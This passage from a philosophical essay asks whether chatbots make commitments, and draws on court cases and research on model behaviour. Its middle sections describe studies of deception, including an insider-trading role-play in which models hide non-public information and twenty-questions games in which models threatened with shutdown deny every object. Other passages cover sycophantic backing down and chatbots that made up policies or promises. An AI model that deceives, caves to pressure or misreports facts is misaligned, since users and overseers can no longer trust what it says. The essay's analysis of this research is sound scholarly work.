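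A player who starts answering implies that there is an object, so the scorekeeper can record that claim along with the three answers. She will find no fault in either version of the game, because a horse fits everything in one and a dog fits everything in the other. She could discover that the system had no right to the implied claim only by comparing repeated draws, as the forecaster does. The forecaster would predict badly if he attributed to the system the belief that the object is a horse. He predicts very well if he treats it as someone who wants to look like a fair player, because such a player would make each answer agree with the earlier ones.

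### Looking for the hidden choice

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simpler game. Each conversation told the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and already contained the reply that it had thought of one. The researchers then asked whether the number was 1, or in other conversations whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. An honest player who has chosen a number says yes only to that number. The rates of "yes" must therefore satisfy

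P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For eleven of the 17 models the sum was below 0.05, which means they answered "no" to almost every number. A forecaster who always predicts "no" will rarely be wrong about those eleven, though each has supposedly chosen one of the ten numbers. Models that did answer "yes" did so mostly to 7. A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model made a choice. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

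Huang and colleagues also played a longer game with 60 objects and up to 250 questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o answered about 75 questions on average before contradicting itself, and it got through all 250 in 13.5% of games. The researchers attribute the contradictions to GPT-4o not having chosen an object. But when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, it still finished only 27.5% of games without a contradiction, so much of the inconsistency must have some other cause.

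Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model that works only from the visible conversation can't keep a hidden choice at all. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and a guesser proposes letters. Suppose the guesser has reached C-A-R and one blank:

1. The visible conversation fits both "cart" and "card".
2. If the word is "cart", the host must say yes to T. If it is "card", the host must say no.
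3. The model has the same text in front of it in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes.
4. It therefore can't be sure of answering correctly in both.

The argument doesn't rule out a model that would settle on "cart" every time it received this conversation. Such a model could play fairly, although anyone who had played it before could guess the word.

To test models in practice, the researchers stopped each game after four turns and copied the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular alternative that also fitted the conversation. They did the same with a game in which the model plays a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. Four models that had only the conversation to work from kept to a single secret in 2% to 26% of runs. When software let the models keep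 private notes and put these back into their context at every turn, the best result rose to 100%. In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues had suggested such a hidden note.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives clearer evidence that the commitment can be absent. Shkolnikov told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so nothing in the model could distinguish a run that later revealed option 3 from one that revealed option 8. The later answers were spread over all ten options. When the text instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A forecaster can therefore attribute the belief "my option is 8" once an 8 has entered the text, but before that he would be attributing a choice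 that didn't exist. A strict scorekeeper might not count "DONE" as a claim to have chosen, since the instructions allowed no other reply.

A model can nevertheless lean towards an answer before it writes one. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model questions such as whether the sum of four numbers was even, which it answered at the end of a short reply. By their measure, the model's preference for its eventual verdict had settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, even when the verdict was wrong. They call this commitment. The term suits prediction, since a forecaster could predict the verdict early, but nobody can hold a model to a verdict it hasn't yet given.

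### Agreeing on cue

Real models differ greatly in how often they give up an answer under pressure. In an invented extreme case, the shop installs an assistant that gives way to 97% of customers who ask "Are you sure?" A forecaster who attributes to it a wish to please will be right 97% of the time without knowing which limit the assistant began with, though that accuracy depends on how it gives way.

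| Reply to a customer who doubts the 90-day limit | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I was wrong. The limit is 30 days." | Correct | Removes the 90-day claim and adds a 30-day claim |
| "Of course, you have 30 days." | Correct | Adds a 30-day claim beside the 90-day claim, which it rules out |
| "You're right to question that." | Correct | Keeps the 90-day claim, with a challenge that nobody has met |

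Even the first reply doesn't explain why the assistant changed its answer. If the assistant gives way equally often to customers who are right and customers who are wrong, its agreement is no evidence about the limit. A scorekeeper who knows this can record the new 30-day claim but refuse to treat the assistant as entitled to it until the assistant points to the returns page.

"Wants to please" may also be too generous a description. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares simple and sophisticated deception using the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have some idea of what its owner will think, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. The owner can find out more by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Similarly, a tester can tell the assistant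 that she will be delighted if it sticks to a correct answer. An assistant that wants to please should then stand firm if it has the right limit, whereas one that has merely learned to back down after "Are you sure?" will back down again. The customer's page looks the same in both cases, but the forecaster needs to know which it is before predicting what the assistant will do in unusual conversations.

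### Saying one thing and believing another

In another invented example, a shop assistant that earns the shop a bonus on every sale tells a customer that a coat is waterproof. When the manager asks the same assistant to pick coats for staff who work outdoors, it rejects this one, saying that the seams leak. The forecaster attributes to it the belief that the coat leaks and a desire to sell it, and predicts that it will steer customers away from reviews that mention rain. The customer records that the assistant has claimed the coat is waterproof, as she would if it were honest but misinformed. If she learns about the staff coats, she can add that the assistant was not entitled to its claim and that it misled her, but she still records the claim as one it made.

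An example can create this split between what a speaker is committed to and what it believes by stipulating the belief. Shanahan and colleagues propose looking for it in real systems by regenerating answers. A system that makes things up will give many different answers to the same question, while a system with wrong information will keep giving the same one. A deceptive system may also repeat itself, but it has to vary what it says according to what its listener already knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer lies about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester can catch these lies by playing both buyers in separate conversations.

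Shkolnikov ran a test of this general kind with a story about insider trading. The model plays a trading program called Alpha, which has traded on a secret tip, and a manager called Amy asks whether it had non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer over the true one. As a forecaster would expect of a deceiver, the preference for the false answer was higher when the text said that Amy didn't know about the tip than when it said she did, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. But with negatively worded questions the difference shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen. Predictions based on the obvious motive, profit, also did badly, since telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would lose the profit, though Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

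Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt that researchers yet have enough clear examples of deception to test a *deception detector*, a method for telling when a model is deliberately misleading someone. To label an example, a researcher must know what the model believes. The three follow Dennett's account of belief, in which one can often guess a creature's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. A dog near unattended food fairly obviously wants to eat it, so its behaviour reveals whether it believes anyone is watching. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. In a plain conversation the model only talks, so they also have no actions to compare with its words.

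Context can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues stated in Gemini's hidden instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then called itself Qwen, and they found it very hard to change its answer without strong evidence or tricks. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, so they think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself. A researcher who had found in an earlier conversation that Gemini believed it was Gemini would have marked "I am Qwen" as a lie, when it was probably an honest mistake. Customers can hold Gemini to the claim whether it was a lie or a mistake.

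A description of a situation can also prompt a model to play a role. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a scene in which the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention and kept its face calm, told the President that the documents were secure, and added, "You have my word." MASK would label this dishonest. Smith and colleagues suspect that Gemini was writing fiction, since people don't usually narrate their own posture when they lie. When they asked Gemini who would probably write such instructions, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

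"You have my word" explicitly expresses a commitment, but the person who typed the President's question was not the President and knew that the scene was made up, so under the rule about shared pretence the line commits nobody to anything. The forecaster can still use the agent's beliefs to predict the next line. For instance, the forecaster can predict that the agent will blame a power cut if the President mentions a gap in the security records.

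Other tests elicit false answers in a game rather than a story. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty questions and write down their chosen object in every reply, so the text recorded a choice. They then copied the game several times and asked about a different remaining object in each copy. A model that kept its object should say yes in exactly one copy. Without a threat, none of the three models ever denied all the objects. When told they would be shut down if they lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.7% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did.

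The researchers call this deception, and "wants to avoid losing" does forecast the rise. But a model fills in its chosen object again in each reply, so when asked about the apple it could have switched to the pear and truthfully answered no. The researchers' measure counts only the yes and no answers, so it can't be used to distinguish such a switch from a lie. A scorekeeper would want to see which object the model had written. If it was still "apple", the "no" contradicts it, but if it had changed to "pear", the model has broken the rule about keeping one object.

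### Text without a speaker

A base model has no assistant role to play unless a hidden passage gives it one. Given half of a newsletter about the hollow Earth, it will probably continue with polar openings and a warm inner sea, and given half of a geology textbook, it will continue with the mantle. A forecaster can predict both by attributing beliefs to the writer the text suggests, and will predict the newsletter better by ignoring what is true.

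Nobody has asserted the new paragraphs in either case. If the user types "Are you sure?" underneath, the model may continue with a defence, a letter from an angry subscriber or a list of other articles, since any of these might follow in a newsletter. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no authentic voice of its own behind the characters it produces. The user of the captain game can stop playing and ask the assistant about the Earth, but the newsletter's reader has nobody to ask unless somebody publishes the text as their own.

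She can still keep score of the imagined writer's commitments, as readers do for the narrator of a novel. If he says on one page that the inner sea is warm and on the next that it has frozen solid, he has contradicted himself, and a careful reader will notice. But nobody owes her a correction, and pointing out the mistake doesn't reduce anyone's authority.

### Would better beliefs close the gap?

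Anyone who thinks a commitment is only a kind of attributed belief can object that these cases involve mistaken attributions. The player of twenty questions never believed that it had an object, the compliant assistant never had a settled view of the limit, and the seller believed all along that the coat leaked. Once the forecaster attributes the right beliefs, the conflict with his predictions disappears. The Qwen experiment supports this objection, since an apparent lie counted as an honest statement after the researchers revised the attributed belief.

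The objector is right that the corrections improve the forecasts. But in the seller's case, the corrected attribution is that it believes the coat leaks, while the claim on the customer's page is that the coat is waterproof. From the seller's belief and its desire for a sale, the forecaster can work out that it will say "waterproof". He can't work out from them that the customer is then entitled to demand a waterproof coat or her money back, because that depends on what saying this to a customer counts as.

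The objector might also attribute to the seller the belief that the customer will hold it to the claim. A clever deceiver does believe this and relies on it, because a customer who didn't take the claim seriously wouldn't buy. But suppose the seller thinks, wrongly, that nobody takes sales talk seriously. The forecaster will predict that the seller makes bolder claims, and the customer can still hold it to them, as the army held the man who took the shilling.

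Evidence about a model's beliefs has some bearing on the score, because a scorekeeper has to distinguish a claim from a line in a play. If a model's replies are full of stage directions, she has reason to ask whether it believes it is writing fiction. Suppose it does, but the person asking about the coat is a real customer who can't know this. The best way to predict the model is then to treat it as a novelist writing a shopkeeper character. But the shop's own assistant has still told the customer that the coat is waterproof.

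## Whose commitments and whose behaviour

The customer writes "the assistant" at the top of her page, and the forecaster writes the same at the top of his sheet, but they may mean different things. When he predicts that seven of the next ten customers will hear "90 days", he is describing software that will run in ten new conversations. When she records the 90-day claim, she is keeping score on whoever made it to her in this one. At least four things could be called the assistant:

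- The *weights* are the numbers that training fixed in the model. They are the same in every conversation and for every business that uses the model.
- The instance is the single conversation that the customer is having.
- The character is the persona that the instance presents, such as a named member of a support team.
- The company is the business that puts the system in front of customers, here the shop.

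The forecast about the next customer applies to the weights together with their settings, which include the shop's hidden text and the way the software draws tokens. With another shop's hidden text, the same weights might answer "14 days" nearly every time.

### What a user talks to

Chalmers (2025) raised the related question of what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin report in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that he rules out the model itself for three reasons. The model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation as the thing people talk to seems to, and it behaves too differently across contexts to have one set of beliefs. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because a service may process one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while each machine also works on other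 people's conversations.

A better candidate is the *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, for example from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers the *thread*, a series of steps in which each step inherits the text history of the one before. The instance in the returns case is close to a thread.

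Suppose a fast model tells the customer "90 days" and a slower one answers when she asks "are you sure?". As scorekeeper, she can keep the same record, because the second model has the earlier answer in its context and she can fairly ask it to defend or retract that answer. The forecaster has to start again, because his 40% came from testing the fast model. Congdon imagines a more extreme case, in which two models take turns producing single tokens. He expects that the text would still be coherent, but doubts that there would be a thread to point to. The customer could still record the claim if one model wrote "returns for" and the other "90 days".

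Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance against the thread in reply to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for any lasting mind. They reply that a model also draws on information it computed while processing earlier tokens. For Llama 3 70B with 100 earlier tokens, they count 64,000 such links to the next prediction (8 in each of 80 layers for each earlier token). A different model that takes over the conversation has only the text to work from, which is a reason to count it as a second individual. A score of commitments depends on what somebody said, which the transcript preserves, so it can be kept whether or not there is a lasting mind. Companies have commitments too, though few people think that a company has a mind.

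Forecasters can attribute beliefs to whichever subject lets them predict best. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who look for the subject whose behaviour is predicted well by a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They agree with Chalmers that the model as a whole fails this test. The returns case is a small example, since attributing a belief to each instance predicted the answers about day 60 better than attributing one belief to the whole model.

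For other predictions, the character is the best thing to attribute attitudes to. Beckmann and Butlin discuss *emergent misalignment*, in which developers train a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and it begins to behave like a villain on unrelated topics. A forecaster who attributes bad intentions to this character can predict how it will behave in conversations that nobody has tried.

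The scorekeeper has less choice about whose commitments to track. If she attributed the commitments from every conversation to the weights, they would soon be entitled to almost nothing. Suppose the model usually makes some claim but denies it in 1% of conversations. The chance of no denial in 300 conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. On MacFarlane's reading of incompatibility, a denial to a stranger would then stop a customer from relying on a correct and well-supported answer. Laurier's reading avoids that result if the denials are groundless, but the scorekeeper would still be keeping score on conversations she can't see.

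The character is not a much better candidate for holding the commitment. If the customer opens a new conversation and says "you told me 90 days last week", the new instance has the same name and manner but no record of the claim. She can complain about last week's answer only to something that has existed since then and can act on the complaint, most obviously the shop.

### Air Canada's chatbot

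*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger's complaint about an answer from the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could request the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel.

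Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the full fare and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada didn't pay. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the linked page, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.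 He also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

Rivers based the ruling on what the chatbot had told one customer, Moffatt, and on his reasonable reliance on it. Rivers never asked how often the chatbot gave this answer. Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. If the airline had corrected the chatbot the next morning, later passengers might have heard the right rule, but Moffatt's claim would have been just as strong.

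Rivers found Air Canada liable for *negligent misrepresentation*, not for breaking a promise. Negligent misrepresentation means roughly that a company carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer lost money by relying on it. In a scorekeeper's terms, Rivers attributed the claim about refunds to Air Canada, found that the airline wasn't entitled to it, and imposed a sanction.

A tribunal's score, unlike a customer's, is official even when it contains an error. Rivers listed the two fares as $794.98 and $845.38, which add up to $1,640.36, but he calculated the damages from a total of $1,630.36. The award was apparently $10 too low, but it was still the amount Air Canada had to pay.

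### A promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court had to rule on a statement that looks much more like a commitment. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, according to City News Service, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and recommended suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. It admitted the mistake after Liang produced official admissions documents. Liang then followed the recommendation and sued the developer in that court for 9,999 yuan.

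The chatbot's commitments in that conversation are easy to track. It said it would pay if it was wrong, and then it agreed that it was wrong, so it was committed to paying. But nobody would have predicted that it would pay, since it had no money and no way to send any.

The court rejected the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that an AI system lacks *civil subject status*, the legal standing of a person or company, and so can't make a legally binding statement of intent by itself. The developer had not authorised the system to make one on the company's behalf either, so the promise was not legally binding on anyone. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

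Differences in the facts and legal claims explain part of the difference between the two rulings. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about Air Canada's own fares, whereas Liang's was describing a university that its provider didn't run. Liang also based a claim on a promise, while Moffatt won on the basis of a false statement. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* separates those two issues. A chatbot may lack the authority to change a company's terms, but the customer may still have reasonably relied on what it said through a channel that the company chose. Some difference remains, because Liang also claimed to have been misled and lost on that too. According to Gowling WLG, Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault and are "pragmatic on accuracy".

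Many such disputes end without a ruling. In April 2025 a support bot named Sam told a user of Cursor, a coding tool, that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that Sam had made up the policy and that Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, wrote on Reddit that the company had no such rule. His post corrected the claim for every customer at once, which no instance of Sam could have done. But it did not change the software, so predicting Sam's next answer depended on whether engineers also made a change.

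A company can also decline to stand by what its chatbot said. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, reports that a car dealer revoked its chatbot's buy-back offer because it was too good. Even if the chatbot had repeated the offer many times, a seller who wanted the money needed to predict what the dealer would do.

Sometimes responsibility falls on the user. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, placed responsibility for an AI agent's entry into a password-protected website on the person who directs the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). The ruling is about access, so it may not extend to what agents say. If it did, and the customer sent her own agent to the shop to arrange the return, the agent's acceptance of store credit would count as her commitment.

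These cases come from different legal systems and answer different legal questions, so they don't add up to a rule. The AI system itself did not end up owing anything in any of them. Courts have a practical reason not to hold a chatbot liable, since a judgment against it would get nobody's money back. That doesn't settle the philosophical question of whether an AI system can have commitments, because legislators could give software a legal status, as they did with companies, and a speaker can be committed to a claim that no court would enforce.

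### Can the model itself be scored?

Several philosophers say no. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, endorses and extends another article's argument against treating models as speakers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to undertake a commitment.
2. Only a speaker who responds to norms of inference *as norms* can undertake one.
3. Training gives a language model statistical regularities in which words follow which.
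4. Behaviour that conforms to a rule isn't yet behaviour that follows it.
5. So a language model doesn't assert anything. It produces simulations of assertion.

Sambrotta calls these outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but no speaker who can answer for them. He also rejects two compromises. The first treats models as partial speakers, like small children, but he thinks models respond to a different kind of norm, a statistical one. The second, *proxy assertion*, treats a model's output as somebody else's claim. He objects that typical exchanges with a model have no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation the model speaks for.

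The objection to proxy assertion holds when someone chats with a general assistant about the Earth's core. It doesn't hold for Air Canada's chatbot, which had an obvious principal, or for the shop's assistant, which answers under the shop's name about the shop's own policy.

The argument against scoring the model itself depends on the second premise and on the assumption that statistical training can't produce the required response to norms. Brandom's story of the shilling gives some reason to doubt the premise, since the man who took the coin was bound without responding to any norm about coins. Sambrotta could reply that the man could be bound only because he already belonged to a community whose norms he could understand. The assumption about training can also be questioned. To predict which words follow "we accept returns for 90 days", a model has to treat day 60 and day 100 differently,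 so a statistical regularity in its text can also be a regularity in inference. That doesn't show that the model treats the inference as correct, as Sambrotta requires, and it is hard to say what further evidence would show that.

Fenoglio avoids the issue of training because he thinks no capability could make a model a bearer of commitments. He believes three conditions hold whenever a person talks to a language model: only the receiver enforces correctness, only people are accountable, and an output has whatever practical standing people give it by taking it up. He applies these conditions even to conventions that groups of models develop among themselves. He regards those as stable patterns that count as norms only if people take them up as norms at some stage of oversight.

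Fenoglio's conclusion depends on how people arrange their practices, because his decisive premise is that a speaker with commitments must stand in a practice of *mutual* assessment. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a place. A shop could try to do this by letting its assistant approve refunds on its own while its answers hold up, and withdrawing the permission after a bad one. Losing that permission would resemble exclusion from the festival in Brandom's example. Fenoglio could answer that the permission always belonged to the shop and that the assistant only exercised it. That answer is convincing as long as the shop bears the cost of every mistake.

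In *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022), the computational linguist David Schlangen argues that language rests on public standards for doing things right. On his view, these standards have authority over speakers, who can and must dispute and negotiate that authority, so taking part in language means helping to shape its norms. An instance can argue with the customer about whether a running jacket counts as a coat, and may persuade her, but what they agree lasts only as long as the conversation unless she repeats it to somebody.

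Ryan Simonelli gives the best-known reason, within Brandom's own framework, for taking models more seriously. His *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) adopts Brandom's distinction between *sentience*, the awareness of living creatures that feel and act in their surroundings, and *sapience*, the capacity to understand concepts. It relies on the premise that grasping a concept consists in mastering its role in inference. If so, a system without feelings could in principle grasp a concept, and a model could have learned a great many inferences from text. An instance that answers "90 days", allows day 60 and refuses day 100 has shown some of that mastery.

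Sambrotta answers that the crucial question is whether a speaker can have conceptual understanding without being accountable for anything. This answer is strong on the narrower matter of bearing commitments, because a speaker can understand a claim without being held to it. An interpreter who translates "we accept returns for 90 days" for a foreign customer understands the sentence, but the customer holds the shop to it. So if Simonelli is right, he has removed one obstacle to keeping score on a model, but somebody still has to show that the model speaks on its own behalf.

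Pete Wolfendale, another philosopher who works with Brandom's ideas, takes an in-between position, holding that language models are in the game of giving and asking for reasons without strictly playing it. It is plausible that something can be in a game in this way. When a four-year-old takes her turn at the family card table, her cards change what everyone else can do. If she plays out of turn, her father puts the card back, and nobody accuses her of cheating. She is in the game, but somebody else answers for her play. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone expects her to become a full player in a few years, and nobody knows whether a model will. But like the child's cards, the assistant's "90 days" affected someone else, changing what the customer could claim and what she could say to her friend.

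### Where score and forecast meet

Each of these views changes what the customer and the forecaster disagree about when the assistant says "90 days" and then refuses to issue the label.

| Who can bear the commitment | Name at the top of the customer's page | Is a forecast of the assistant about the same subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Only companies or users | The shop | Never |
| Nobody, as with the Hangzhou promise | None | There is no score to compare |
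| The instance | The instance | Yes for the rest of this conversation, no for the next customer |
| The model is in the game without playing it | The instance for what it said, the shop for what it owes | Only for what the instance said |

If only companies and users bear commitments, the score of commitments and the forecast of the assistant's behaviour are about different subjects. The assistant then can't break its word, because it never gave it. In the games that Shi and colleagues ran, a model that broke an announcement would only have produced two outputs that don't match, and no player would have wronged another.

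The step from "ought" to "will" changes too. It relied on the premise that the assistant mostly does what its commitments require, but an assistant without commitments can't meet or fail that requirement. The shop needs a replacement premise:

1. The shop is committed to accepting returns for 90 days and printing labels for customers within the limit.
2. It controls its software well enough that the software mostly does what the shop is committed to.
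3. So the assistant will probably print the label.

The second line is a claim about testing and engineering. It was false in the invented results, where the assistant usually didn't print the label after answering 90 days. The shop's manager could fix this by rewriting the hidden text or by having an ordinary program handle labels. The customer could also forecast the shop's own behaviour, such as whether its staff will honour the answer when she shows them a screenshot. The score and the forecast would then both be about the shop, and the gap between them would be the familiar one between what a business owes and what it does.

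If the instance can bear commitments, its refusal both breaks its own commitment and falsifies a prediction about its behaviour. The forecaster can watch whether the customer's objection makes the instance print the label, and if it does, she can credit the instance with having kept its word. The commitment and the prediction concern the same instance only until the conversation ends. After that, a forecast of the answer the next customer will get concerns the model's weights and settings, while the first customer's unmet claim either lapses or passes to the shop.

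Wolfendale's position splits responsibility between the instance and the shop. The customer can challenge the instance, since only it can immediately give a source for "90 days", and she can record that it contradicted itself. But she takes the coat to the shop. People already treat a junior clerk this way, though unlike the instance, a clerk who gives enough wrong answers has to face the customers again the next morning.
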